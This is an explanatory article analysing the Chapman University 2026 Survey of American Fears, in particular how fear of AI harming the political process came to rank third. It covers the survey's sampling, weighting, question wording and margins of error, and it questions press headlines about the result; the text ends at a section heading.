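# Fear of AI's effects on politics in Chapman University's 2026 Survey of American Fears

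## What is the Survey of American Fears, and how does it measure fear?

In October 2026 Chapman University, in California, reported that 51.9% of US adults were afraid or very afraid of artificial intelligence (AI) harming the political process. Only corrupt government officials (61.1%) and US involvement in another world war (58%) were more common fears in the university's annual Survey of American Fears. Fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh, at 49.7%. No fear about AI had reached the top ten before.

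Chapman announced the results on 20 October in a release titled *AI Enters Americans' Top 10 Fears in Chapman's 2026 Survey*. The percentages come from カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese press account of that release. The English wording of the two AI fears comes from Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the transcript of a US radio segment.

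### Who runs the survey, and what it is for

Chapman University has run the survey every year since 2014, except in 2020, when the Covid pandemic prevented it. Each round is called a "wave"; the 2025 round was Wave 11 and the 2026 round is Wave 12. Fieldwork usually takes place in spring, and the results come out in autumn (Chapman University, 2025). The researchers ran the seventh wave early, in January 2021, to partly make up for the missed year. In most years, Chapman publishes the top-ten list of fears a few days before Halloween, and news organisations report it.

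The Earl Babbie Research Center, a social-science institute in Chapman's Wilkinson College, runs the survey with the college's Henley Social Sciences Laboratory. Christopher Bader, a professor of sociology, founded the survey, and Chapman University's *What Scares You?* (2024) names him as its lead investigator. Bader's colleagues, who go by "Team Fear", divide the topics among themselves. The survey page lists John Compton for election fears, Steven Pfaff for fear of political corruption, and Ann Gordon for responses to disasters. Students help write the questions and analyse the answers.

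*Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) describes the survey's aim as collecting yearly data on what Americans fear, the characteristics of the people who hold each fear, and how fears go together with other attitudes and behaviour. (The three work for SSRS, the polling firm that carried out the 2025 wave.) Because of this broad aim, respondents in 2025 also answered questions about religion, voting, news habits, homelessness, loneliness, and whether the government is concealing what it knows about the moon landing.

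In *Fear Itself*, a book that draws on five years of the survey's data, Bader and three co-authors argue that persistent fear impairs people's decisions and weakens trust and civic life. Fear can have these effects whether or not the danger is real. The survey's questions therefore measure how much respondents fear an event, not how likely they think it is or what they know about it.

### Four answers, one percentage

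For nearly every fear, respondents answer the same question, "How afraid are you of the following?", by choosing "very afraid", "afraid", "slightly afraid" or "not afraid" for each item in a short list. The 2025 survey included more than 65 fears (Chapman University, 2025), ranging from needles and sharks to financial collapse. The survey software shuffled the items within each list, keeping some related items together, so that no fear always came first.

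The standard scale has no "don't know" option. Respondents could skip a question, but Rapoport and colleagues found that 97% of them answered every one. So even people who had never thought about a subject would usually have picked a level of fear for it.

Chapman then adds the percentages of respondents who answered "afraid" and "very afraid". This sum is the item's fear share, and it alone determines the item's rank, according to Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025). In 2025, for example, 40.5% of respondents were very afraid of corrupt government officials and 28.5% were afraid, which gives a fear share of 69.1% after rounding. The ranking does not distinguish between the 20.5% who were slightly afraid and the 10.4% who were not afraid at all.

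This procedure ranks fears by how many people hold them at or above a certain level. It does not rank them by strength. Suppose that 100 residents of a town answer the question about two invented items, wasps and flooding:

| | Very afraid | Afraid | Slightly afraid | Not afraid | Fear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasps | 2 | 50 | 8 | 40 | 52% |
| Flooding | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 50% |

Wasps rank first in the last column, but 45 people are very afraid of flooding and only two are very afraid of wasps. Similarly, 90 people have at least some fear of flooding, compared with 60 for wasps. A headline writer who saw only the last column might wrongly report that the town is more scared of wasps than of floods.

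The same thing happens in Chapman's real figures. In 2025 cyber-terrorism had the fourth-highest fear share, at 55.9%, while not having enough money for the future was eleventh, at about 52%. The detailed tables in Rapoport and colleagues split those totals and show that 33.2% of respondents were very afraid of running short of money, against 24.3% for cyber-terrorism. If Chapman ranked by "very afraid" alone, money would rise to second, behind only corrupt officials, and cyber-terrorism would drop to eighteenth. Either ranking is valid, depending on whether the aim is to measure how many people have a fear or how many feel it strongly.

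Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, missed this distinction and took the ranking to mean that people are "more scared of AI" than of a relative's terminal diagnosis, although the article later advises caution about the exact order. The survey item was "people I love becoming seriously ill", which does not mention cancer or terminal illness. Its fear share was 51.8%, 0.1 percentage points below that of AI harming politics. More importantly, no respondent compared the two. Each person rated each fear separately and could have been very afraid of both. Comparing how strongly people felt the two fears would require at least the split between "afraid" and "very afraid", which カラパイア and Marketplace do not give for 2026.

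Chapman seems to leave some respondents out when it calculates certain shares. Four items in the 2025 questionnaire, including "being unemployed", had a fifth answer, "doesn't apply to me". Of all respondents, 32.3% were afraid or very afraid of unemployment, but Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) lists the figure as 44.6%, up from 30.1% the year before. Excluding the 27.7% who said the question did not apply to them gives roughly the higher figure. Much of the apparent 14.5-point rise therefore probably reflects a change in who was counted. The 2025 item on AI replacing people in the workforce does not have this problem because it had only the four standard answers.

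### The people behind the percentages

According to カラパイア, 1,221 adults answered the 2026 survey online in April. Chapman published the results six months later. Marketplace points out that the survey took place before local opposition to AI data centres hardened. It also came well before the last weeks of the autumn midterm campaign.

Neither outlet names the firm that collected the 2026 data or describes how it found respondents. GfK collected the data for the first three waves and SSRS has done so since Wave 4, so SSRS probably collected the 2026 data too. The description below is of the 2025 design.

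In 2025 SSRS drew the sample from its Opinion Panel, a standing group of survey takers. The panel is probability-based, which means that SSRS recruits its members by random sampling. It finds most of them by choosing random addresses from the US Postal Service's list, and adds others by dialling random prepaid mobile numbers. People cannot sign themselves up, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers.

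SSRS emailed invitations for Chapman's survey to 1,999 panel members between 24 March and 8 April 2025. Those who finished received an electronic gift card, and half of them took 12 minutes or less. SSRS included questions to catch people who were not reading or not answering seriously, and also checked for respondents who had rushed or given the same answer all the way down a list. It removed six people for these reasons, leaving 1,015.

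That is a completion rate of 51%. The overall response rate was only 2%, because it also counts everyone who ignored or declined the original invitation to join the panel. The overall rate is the better indicator of how far the final sample was from a pure random draw. Results with a rate this low can still be accurate, but that depends heavily on whether the people who take part resemble those who do not, once the pollster has adjusted for the differences it can see.

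SSRS made this adjustment by weighting the answers, so that some people's count more than others'. It first corrected for each person's chance of being invited. It then adjusted the weights for one characteristic at a time, repeating the process until the sample matched the adult population on all of them. The characteristics included age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party identification, voter registration and frequency of internet use. Matching on party is particularly important for questions about politics, because a sample with too many Democrats or Republicans could distort the results.

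The 2025 survey sampled only panel members who took surveys in English, and all respondents answered online. Some other surveys on the same panel are slightly broader. For example, the one in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) had 26 interviews in Spanish and 30 by telephone, out of 1,031. SSRS applied a statistical correction so that people with internet access would represent those without it, but about 92% of Chapman's weighted 2025 sample still went online several times a day or more. This might affect answers about AI more than answers about sharks, because people who live mostly offline may have quite different impressions of the technology, and the correction can provide only an estimate of how they would have answered.

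### How precise is 51.9%?

Even a perfectly run survey of 1,221 people would give a slightly different result each time, because each random draw picks different people. The margin of error expresses this variation: in 95 of 100 repeated samples, the survey's percentage would fall within that distance of the true one. The formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the percentage as a fraction, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the average that takes in 95% of a bell curve.

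The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of a survey's results. Variance rises because, when some answers count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people. Rapoport and colleagues calculate the design effect by multiplying the number of respondents by the sum of their squared weights, then dividing by the square of the sum of the weights. If everyone has the same weight, the design effect is 1. Four respondents with weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would give 4 × 5.5 / 16, or about 1.38. Chapman's 2025 survey had a design effect of 1.35, so its 1,015 respondents provided about as much information as a simple random sample of 750. The margin of error was ±3.6 points.

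No design effect for 2026 appears in the press accounts, but borrowing the 2025 value gives a reasonable estimate. For AI harming the political process, p is 0.519 and n is 1,221:

1.96 × √(1.35 × 0.519 × 0.481 / 1,221) ≈ 0.033

or about ±3.3 points. Leaving out the design effect would give ±2.8, which is too optimistic.

Other surveys that SSRS ran on its panel in 2026 suggest that the borrowed design effect is about right. The Pew Research Center survey, from March, had a margin of ±3.5 points with 1,031 respondents, which implies a design effect of about 1.3. A July survey of the same size, described in a methods report by SSRS (2026), had a margin of ±3.4 points, which implies about 1.24. Either value would lower Chapman's margin only slightly, to between 3.1 and 3.2 points. If Chapman used a different firm or a rougher sample in 2026, the margin could be larger, but even a design effect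 of 2 would raise it only to about ±4 points.

Using the 2025 value, the share of US adults who were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics in April 2026 was probably between 48.6% and 55.2%. It is fair to say that about half of adults held this fear, but the estimate is too close to 50% to establish that a majority did. The range accounts only for random sampling error. Rapoport and colleagues caution that question wording, inaccurate answers and the selection of respondents can add other errors.

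## How did the 2026 survey word its questions about AI?

In 2026 Chapman asked about at least five fears involving AI, up from one in 2025. The wording below comes from press accounts, not from the 2026 questionnaire. Marketplace puts the key words of two items in quotation marks, which suggests they match Chapman's release. David Brancaccio, the reporter on the radio segment, describes the other three in his own words.

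| Subject | Closest wording for 2026 | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | AI "harming the political process" | Press quotation |
| Economy | AI "hurting the economy" | Press quotation |
| Environment | AI hurting the environment | Press paraphrase |
| Jobs | AI replacing humans at work | Press paraphrase |
| Relationships | AI harming personal relationships | Press paraphrase |

The jobs item is the only one whose earlier wording is known. In the 2025 questionnaire, which Rapoport and colleagues reproduce, it reads "Artificial Intelligence (AI) replacing people in the workforce". Chapman probably kept that wording in 2026, in which case "humans at work" is Brancaccio's paraphrase.

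The wording of the politics item is fairly certain because other accounts of the release are consistent with it. *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!* (Ayhan, 2026), a Turkish translation of an article from the science news site Phys.org, has a phrase that translates back into English as "AI harming the political process". The Japanese phrase in カラパイア is looser, roughly "bad effects of AI on politics". Tangermann writes "hurting" instead of "harming", which probably makes little difference.

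These items probably followed the survey's usual question, "How afraid are you of the following?" In 2025 the survey used that wording for the jobs item and 34 other fears. For disasters, wars and similar crises, it used slightly different wording that referred to "the following events", and for crimes it asked, "How afraid are you of being the victim of the following crimes?" The 2025 questionnaire did not define AI, so respondents might have pictured a chatbot, a factory robot or the software that selects posts on social media.

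### What "harming the political process" could mean

The word "harming" builds a bad outcome into the item. As with the other fears in Chapman's survey, the answers show how afraid people are of that outcome, not how likely they think it is.

Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 1-in-20 chance of wrecking an election, but dreads the possibility and answers "very afraid". Her brother is certain that AI is already making political advertising worse, but he finds this tiresome rather than frightening and answers "slightly afraid". Only the woman counts towards the 51.9%, although her brother is much surer that AI does harm.

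A German-language news report, pressetext's *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI*, presents respondents' fear as a belief, stating that more than half see AI as harmful to the political process. Many people probably have both, but Chapman's figure does not show how many expect harm.

The answer "not afraid" is just as hard to interpret. It could come from someone who thinks AI will leave politics unchanged, hopes AI will improve it, expects harm but feels calm about it, or has no interest in politics.

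"Political process" is vague too. It could mean elections, public debate, lawmaking or the daily work of government. A respondent thinking of fake videos of candidates and another thinking of lobbying by technology companies could have chosen the same answer. Tangermann quotes Bader, the survey's founder, referring more broadly to AI's potential impact on "our political system", which could also include the courts and the constitution. No fear item in 2025 had a follow-up question asking for reasons, and the press accounts mention none for 2026, so the survey cannot show which meaning most people had in mind.

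The item also doesn't specify who or what does the harm. AI is the grammatical subject, but the harm could come from a campaign, a foreign government or a private citizen using AI, or from an AI system doing damage that nobody intended. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the threat that future AI might pose to human survival from the danger of people using AI to hurt others. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concludes that Americans are much more worried about the people using it. People with either worry could have answered "very afraid" to Chapman's politics item.

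The most common fear in the survey, "corrupt government officials", names a kind of person but leaves respondents to imagine the damage, whereas the politics item names a technology and the damage but not the person responsible. Someone who expects dishonest officials to mislead voters with AI has reason to fear both. The ranking therefore doesn't show that Americans blame officials more than they blame AI for the state of politics.

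Some of the other AI items have similar problems. "Hurting the economy" could refer to job losses, a stock-market crash or higher electricity bills, so it overlaps with the jobs item and with "economic/financial collapse", a separate fear on Chapman's list. Marketplace links the environment item to a story about data centres' water use, but Brancaccio's description of the item does not mention data centres. "Harming personal relationships" does not specify whether it means respondents' own relationships or other people's.

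Unlike the politics and economy items, the jobs item, "replacing people in the workforce", describes a change without calling it bad. Someone who looks forward to machines doing dull or dangerous work can sensibly answer "not afraid", but hardly anyone would welcome harm to politics or the economy. This difference alone might lead somewhat more people to report fear on the politics and economy items than on the jobs item, even if they worry equally about all three subjects.

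### How wording and order can change the answers

Some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, a well-known problem in survey research called acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a test in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Interviewers asked one random group whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the United States, and 59.6% agreed. They asked another random group whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and 56.8% agreed. The two figures add up to 116.4%, but they should have added up to about 100% if people had responded only to the content.

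Chapman's fear questions are less prone to this problem because respondents choose a level of fear instead of agreeing or disagreeing. Survey methodologists often recommend such scales for that reason. The scale is still one-sided, however, because three of its four answers express some fear and none expresses hope.

A survey that asks about both benefits and harms can give a very different impression from one that asks only about harms. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21.2% must have agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, since a technology can have both good and bad side effects.

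Another approach is to ask people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. Chapman's scale cannot identify people in the middle group, some of whom may well be "afraid" of AI harming politics but enthusiastic about its uses elsewhere.

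The order of the answers may also matter. People who read a list of answers on a screen tend to favour the earlier ones slightly, and in 2025 the fear scale always began with "very afraid". SSRS reversed the answers for some respondents on other questions, such as party identification, but the questionnaire has no such instruction for the fear items. AP-NORC (2026) reversed the answers for half of its sample when it asked whether the country was heading in the right direction, so that any such preference would roughly cancel out. A fixed order might have raised all of Chapman's fear shares a little, but it should have affected the ranking less because nearly all the items use the same scale.

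The order of the questions can have a larger effect, particularly when similar questions follow one another. In *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (2002), David Moore describes a 1997 Gallup experiment that asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether his vice-president, Al Gore, was. The other half were asked about Gore first. Clinton was called honest by 50% of those asked about him first and 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was 18 points in answers to the first question, but only 3 points in answers to the second. People seem to have adjusted their second answer to fit better with their first.

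The same thing could happen with a list of AI fears. A respondent who has just said "afraid" about the economy may be somewhat more inclined to say "afraid" about politics too. If so, the percentages of respondents who fear each AI item would be closer together than if each respondent rated only one.

Shuffling the items does not remove this effect. It only spreads it evenly, so that no item always gains or loses from its position. Suppose that Chapman put the five AI items in one list and shuffled them. The politics item would come first for about a fifth of the 1,221 respondents, or 244 people. The other 977 would already have rated at least one other danger from AI. Chapman could compare the two groups, but with the 2025 design effect of 1.35 and fear shares near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be

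1.96 × √(1.35 × 0.25 × (1/244 + 1/977)) ≈ 0.08

or about ±8 points. The comparison could easily miss an order effect as large as the ones in the Gallup experiment.

The press accounts do not give the position of the AI items in the 2026 questionnaire. In 2025, respondents answered questions about their party, their votes in two presidential elections and how often they watched Fox News, CNN and MSNBC before they rated any fears. If Chapman kept this order in 2026, respondents had been thinking about partisan politics a few minutes before they rated the item on AI and politics. The 2025 item on AI replacing workers had a more specific problem. Its list came straight after one that included "being unemployed", so respondents had just considered losing their own jobs.

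Chapman could measure some of these effects by asking random halves of the sample different questions. It did this in 2025 for political violence, when it asked half of the respondents whether violence was sometimes acceptable and the other half whether they would personally damage property. Asking half about "AI harming the political process" and half about "AI changing the political process" would show how much of the 51.9% depends on the verb.

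### From robots to the political process

Ayhan reports that the researchers added separate questions about fears of AI for the first time in 2026. That seems right for the set of questions, but the survey had covered AI long before. The sociologist Paul McClure used data from an early wave, with 1,541 respondents, in *"You're Fired," Says the Robot* (2018). McClure classified people as "technophobes" if they feared robots, AI and technology they did not understand.

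These subjects have not appeared every year. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2022* (2022), which is in alphabetical order, has no entry beginning with "AI" or "Artificial intelligence". *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) includes the jobs item as "AI Replacing People in the Workforce". The 2025 list has the same wording, except that "AI" is written as "Artificial Intelligence (AI)". The 2024 version may just be a shortened label. Even if respondents saw only the abbreviation, most would probably have recognised it by then.

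Chapman's comparison of the 2024 and 2026 results leaves the 2024 figure for the jobs item blank and gives the difference as "N/A", although the 2024 list has a figure of 46.8%. This is more likely an oversight than a sign that the question changed too much to compare, because the comparison has the same blank for "collapse of the electrical grid", which has an identical label in both lists.

A summary of the 2025 survey by Chapman University lists "AI technology" as a topic, but the jobs item was the only fear item that mentioned AI. It appeared in a shuffled list with four items that did not concern work: technology the respondent does not understand, cyber-terrorism, corporate tracking of personal data, and government tracking of personal data. "Corrupt government officials" was in a separate list, with government use of drones and restrictions on firearms.

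If Chapman placed the new items next to the jobs item in 2026, the jobs item was surrounded by different questions than in 2025, even if its wording stayed the same. Someone who had just rated the damage that AI might do to politics, the economy, the environment and relationships might well have answered it differently from someone who had just rated cyber-terrorism. Comparisons of the jobs item between the two years have to allow for this possible effect.

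### The questions about hope

In 2026 Chapman also asked how people felt about new technologies, and hope was one possible response. According to Marketplace, respondents were more hopeful than afraid about new ways to produce clean energy and about medical advances that would help people live longer. They were more afraid than hopeful about companies using technology to monitor employees, about genetically engineered babies, and about people forming romantic relationships with AI.

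Marketplace does not give the exact questions, answer options or percentages. If respondents had to choose between hope and fear, people who felt both equally may have had no accurate answer. If they rated hope and fear separately, Chapman could work out how many felt both. The phrase "more hopeful than afraid" could describe results from either design.

The descriptions also influence the answers, much as "harming" does in the politics item. "Clean" energy and longer lives are benefits by definition, so it is not surprising that people felt hopeful about them. Monitoring employees sounds unpleasant. A summary box on Ayhan's page, labeled as AI-written, calls the monitoring "constant". If Chapman's question used that word, it would have made the practice sound worse. Respondents might have felt differently about software that warns employees when a machine is unsafe, even if it used the same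 cameras.

Marketplace mentions five technologies, and only the romance example refers to AI by name. None of the five concerns AI's effect on politics or the economy. Someone who fears AI-written propaganda but hopes AI will help voters understand complicated ballot measures could have reported the fear in Chapman's survey, but not the hope.

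## Where did fear for politics rank against the economy, jobs and corrupt officials?

Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third in 2026. It was well behind fear of corrupt government officials, but only slightly ahead of several other fears, including fear of AI hurting the economy. Fear of AI replacing workers did not reach the top ten.

| Rank | Fear | Fear share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 61.1% |
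| 2 | The US becoming involved in another world war | 58.0% |
| 3 | AI harming the political process | 51.9% |
| 4 | People I love becoming seriously ill | 51.8% |
| 5= | People I love dying | 50.6% |
| 5= | Economic/financial collapse | 50.6% |
| 7 | AI hurting the economy | 49.7% |
| 8 | Government tracking of personal data | 48.9% |
| 9 | Biological warfare | 48.2% |
| 10 | A terrorist attack | 47.3% |

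カラパイア lists all ten percentages, and Ayhan gives the same figures. The wording in the table follows the 2025 questionnaire, except for the two AI items. The fears ranked third to tenth are within 4.6 percentage points of one another, half the gap between first and third.

For the other three AI items, Marketplace gives approximate ranks but no percentages. AI hurting the environment came just behind high medical bills, which ranked 18th. AI replacing humans at work and AI harming personal relationships were also in the top 25, just behind climate change and Iran using nuclear weapons. All three ranked below tenth place, so each was feared by at most 47.3% of respondents. Chapman University's 2025 figure for the jobs item, 49.2%, can't be used for 2026 because it would have ranked the item eighth.

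### How to test a gap between two fears

One fear can be more common than another even when their margins of error overlap. With the margin of error included, the range is about 48.6% to 55.2% for fear of AI's effects on politics and about 54.8% to 61.2% for fear of world war. Calling the two tied because these ranges overlap slightly is a common shortcut, but it often misses real differences and ignores the fact that the same 1,221 people rated both fears.

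That fact matters because people who fear both things, or neither, don't affect the gap. Suppose that 52 out of 100 people fear wasps and 50 fear hornets. If only ten fear both, then 42 fear only wasps and 40 fear only hornets, and another sample could easily reverse the order. If 50 fear both, then two fear only wasps and nobody fears only hornets. In a simple random sample, the margin of error on this two-point gap would be about ±18 points in the first case and ±3 in the second.

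The general formula is

margin of error of the gap = 1.96 × √(design effect × (b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

where b is the share of respondents who fear only the first item, c is the share who fear only the second, and n is the number of respondents. To see where it comes from, give each respondent a score of 1 for fearing only the first item, −1 for fearing only the second, and 0 for fearing both or neither. The average score is b − c, which is the gap. The average of the squared scores is b + c, because squaring turns −1 into 1. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance of the scores, b + c − (b − c)². The rest of the formula is the same as for a single percentage.

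The press accounts do not give b or c for any pair of fears, but the published fear shares limit the values b and c could take. For some pairs, those limits are enough to settle the comparison. The calculations below use the 2025 design effect of 1.35.

### Corrupt officials and world war

The gap between corrupt officials and the politics item is 9.2 points. The two fear shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents must have feared both. If the overlap was that small, 48.1% feared only corrupt officials and 38.9% feared only AI's effect on politics. The margin of error would then be

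1.96 × √(1.35 × (0.481 + 0.389 − 0.092²) / 1,221) ≈ 0.060

or ±6.0 points. At the other extreme, everyone who feared AI harming politics also feared corrupt officials, and the margin would be only ±1.9 points. The gap of 9.2 points is larger than sampling error in both cases, and in every case between them. Even with the smallest possible overlap, the design effect would have to be above 3 to change this result, more than double the 2025 value.

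The true overlap is probably much larger than 13%. Corrupt officials also came first in the 2025 survey, and the Chapman sociologist Steven Pfaff attributed that fear to a perception that "money has distorted the political process", according to The Independent. He added that people think powerful interests get their way at the expense of voters and the public good. Someone who thinks this might well expect the same interests to use AI for the same purpose, and answer "afraid" to both items. The first- and third-ranked fears could therefore partly reflect the same distrust of how politics works.

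World war leads the politics item by 6.1 points, a gap that exceeds sampling error if at least 11% of respondents feared both. If the two fears were unrelated, about 30% would have feared both (58% of 51.9%). The overlap would fall to 11% only if people who fear world war were much less likely than others to fear AI's effects on politics, which is unlikely. So the politics item almost certainly belongs below both of the fears that outranked it in the survey.

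### Politics against the economy

The politics item leads the economy item by only 2.2 points, and here the overlap decides the result.

Suppose first that 42% of respondents feared both. Then 9.9% feared only the harm to politics and 7.7% feared only the harm to the economy. The margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(1.35 × (0.099 + 0.077 − 0.022²) / 1,221) ≈ 0.027

or ±2.7 points. The 2.2-point lead is smaller than that, so it could easily be chance.

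Now suppose that 46% feared both, which leaves 5.9% who feared only the harm to politics and 3.7% who feared only the harm to the economy. The margin becomes

1.96 × √(1.35 × (0.059 + 0.037 − 0.022²) / 1,221) ≈ 0.020

or ±2.0 points, and the lead is just large enough to count as real. A design effect above about 1.6 would reverse even this result.

The first lead is about 121 people to 94, and the second is about 72 to 45. Both are differences of 27 people, but that difference is more convincing when fewer people are on the other side.

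The dividing line is an overlap of about 45%, which would require 91% of the people who feared AI hurting the economy to also fear AI harming politics. A large overlap is likely, because both items concern AI and people tend to give similar answers to similar questions. But 91% would be very high for two items about different kinds of harm, especially since people could easily answer "slightly afraid" to one and "afraid" to the other, which would put them on opposite sides of the cut-off. The survey therefore gives weak evidence, at best, that fear for politics is more common than fear for the economy.

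According to Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025), the survey's complete data sets go to the Association of Religion Data Archives, a public online archive, on a rolling basis. Once the 2026 file is there, which may be soon, anyone will be able to count the respondents who feared only one of the two.

### How secure is third place?

The table below applies the same calculation to every other fear in the top ten. It shows how many respondents would have to fear both that item and the politics item for the gap between them to exceed sampling error. The last column gives the overlap expected if the two fears were unrelated, which is the product of their shares. A positive gap means the politics item had the higher share.

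| Politics item compared with | Gap in points | Overlap needed | Overlap if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt officials | −9.2 | Any | 32% |
| World war | −6.1 | 11% | 30% |
| Loved ones seriously ill | +0.1 | None is enough | 27% |
| Loved ones dying | +1.3 | 49% | 26% |
| Financial collapse | +1.3 | 49% | 26% |
| AI hurting the economy | +2.2 | 45% | 26% |
| Government tracking of data | +3.0 | 40% | 25% |
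| Biological warfare | +3.7 | 34% | 25% |
| Terrorist attack | +4.6 | 25% | 25% |

Most pairs of fears probably overlap more than the last column suggests, because some people are more fearful in general or readier to choose "afraid" on a survey. Even a weak link between the fears would make the lead over a terrorist attack larger than sampling error. The leads over biological warfare and government tracking are harder to judge, because they would exceed sampling error only if the fears overlapped much more than unrelated fears would, which is possible.

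For each of the leads over financial collapse and the death of loved ones, however, about 97% of the people with the lower-ranked fear would also have to fear AI harming politics. There is no reason to expect that of people who fear losing a parent or child.

Making nine comparisons also increases the likelihood of a misleading result by chance, so a gap that barely passes the test deserves less confidence than one that passes easily. The politics item ranked third among the people who answered the survey, but among all US adults it could plausibly rank anywhere from third to about eighth. It is therefore safer to describe it as one of several fears that about half of Americans share.

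### Does the concern go beyond jobs?

Bader's main comment on the AI results, which Tangermann quotes in English, was that people worry "not just about what AI might mean for their jobs" but also about its possible impact on the political system and the economy. Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman, similarly said that fears about AI are much broader than automation and job losses, according to a summary of his remarks in Madata.GR's Greek news report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026).

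The ranking supports them to a limited extent. The jobs item had a fear share of at most 47.3%, so the politics item led it by at least 4.6 points. As in the comparison with a terrorist attack, a gap of that size exceeds sampling error if people who fear one of the two things are even slightly more likely to fear the other. That seems a safe assumption for two items about AI. The actual gap is probably wider, since the jobs item ranked some way below tenth place.

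The gap also means that at least 4.6% of respondents were afraid of AI harming politics but not of AI replacing workers. The actual share could be several times higher, because people who feared only the replacement of workers would have narrowed the gap.

On Marketplace, Brancaccio tells listeners that the result "isn't 'robots stole my job'" but worry about AI's systemic effects. This goes further than Bader, who said "not just", and the survey does not support it. Fear of AI replacing workers was in the top 25 of a list that had more than 65 fears a year earlier. A warehouse worker who expects robots to replace workers across the whole industry could also have answered "very afraid" to the economy item while thinking only of jobs.

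The jobs item also differs from Bader's description of it. If the 2025 wording still applied, respondents were asked about AI replacing "people in the workforce", not about their own jobs. A retired teacher could fear that for the sake of former pupils. Someone else might worry about one particular job but not about the workforce as a whole, and the item would not record that worry. So some of what Bader counts as personal worry is worry about society.

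The more neutral wording of the jobs item may also explain part of the gap. The item on personal relationships is a fairer comparison because, if Brancaccio's paraphrase is close to the original, it used the same verb as the politics item, "harming". The share of respondents who feared harm to relationships was also at least 4.6 points lower than the share who feared harm to politics, so that verb alone cannot have put an AI fear in third place.

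### "More scared of AI than a loved one getting cancer"

The headline on Tangermann's article depends on the comparison between third and fourth place. They are 0.1 percentage points apart, which is about one of the 1,221 respondents.

Even that is more exact than the published figures allow. Both percentages are rounded to one decimal place, so the unrounded gap could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2 points. Respondents also have different weights, so if one person with a large weight had chosen "slightly afraid" instead of "afraid" on the politics item, the order of the two fears could have reversed and the headline would have had no basis.

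The gap between fear of a loved one's illness and fear of AI harming politics is not statistically meaningful, however much the two groups of respondents overlap. The margin of error would be smallest, at about ±0.2 points, if everyone who feared a loved one's illness also feared AI harming politics, and even that is larger than the gap. If the two fears were unrelated, the margin would be about ±4.6 points.

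The article's text makes a broader claim than its headline. After naming the politics and economy items, Tangermann writes that anxieties about AI scare Americans more than the illness or death of people they love. But fewer Americans feared AI hurting the economy (49.7%) than feared a loved one's serious illness (51.8%) or death (50.6%), and the other three AI items ranked lower still. An equally selective writer could have written a headline saying that Americans are more scared of losing a loved one than of AI wrecking the economy. The gap supporting that headline would have been larger than the one supporting the actual headline, though still not a convincing one.

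The trouble is partly that the survey has no item on AI in general. It splits the subject into at least five dangers, and each gets its own place in the ranking. One way to compare whole subjects would be to count everyone who feared at least one item on each. If 42% of respondents feared AI's effects on both politics and the economy, for example, then 59.6% feared at least one of them:

51.9 + 49.7 − 42 = 59.6

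That is more than for any single fear except corrupt officials. But the same method would raise the figure for loved ones, because some people fear a loved one's illness more than their death, or the reverse. It would also favour subjects with more items. AI had five items and loved ones had two, which would give AI an advantage that had little to do with how people felt.

カラパイア describes the result better, reporting that the AI fears are almost level with the fears about loved ones. Madata.GR makes a smaller mistake. It opens by saying that 51.9% of respondents worry about AI's "effect", and only later explains that the figure refers to politics. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would think it measured worry about AI in general.

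Marketplace wrote under its headline that "we're more afraid of AI than we are of climate change". That fits the survey items on politics and the economy, but in the same transcript Brancaccio places two other AI fears, about jobs and relationships, just behind climate change.

Brancaccio also suggests that anyone who wants to make the world better could use the list to decide where to start. This has at least two problems. First, some common fears are of things nobody can prevent. Many people fear the death of loved ones because it happens to nearly everyone, and no policy will change that. Second, if sampling error can reorder most of the places between third and eighth, the exact order is a poor reason to work on one of those problems before another.

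### What the top ten leaves out

Ashley Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, said in remarks quoted by Tangermann that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story" and that many fears had become less common in 2026, although many others had increased.

The published top ten leaves out more than half of the AI results. It includes fears about AI's effects on politics and the economy, but not on jobs, relationships or the environment. The cut-off at ten has no statistical meaning, and a fear in eleventh place could be only a fraction of a point behind the one in tenth. Someone who read only the top ten couldn't tell, and might conclude that Americans are not much concerned about the three omitted effects.

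A fear can also enter the top ten without becoming more common. Biological warfare entered the list in 2026, and Ayhan quotes Bader as linking an increase in fear of biological warfare and terrorism to a general sense of uncertainty. But the share of respondents who feared biological warfare was 52.3% in 2025, according to Chapman University, and 48.2% in 2026, a drop small enough to be chance. Terrorist attacks also entered the top ten, although Tangermann cites them as a fear that fewer people reported. Both moved up the ranking because other fears fell further.

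## Did AI enter the top ten because fear of it grew?

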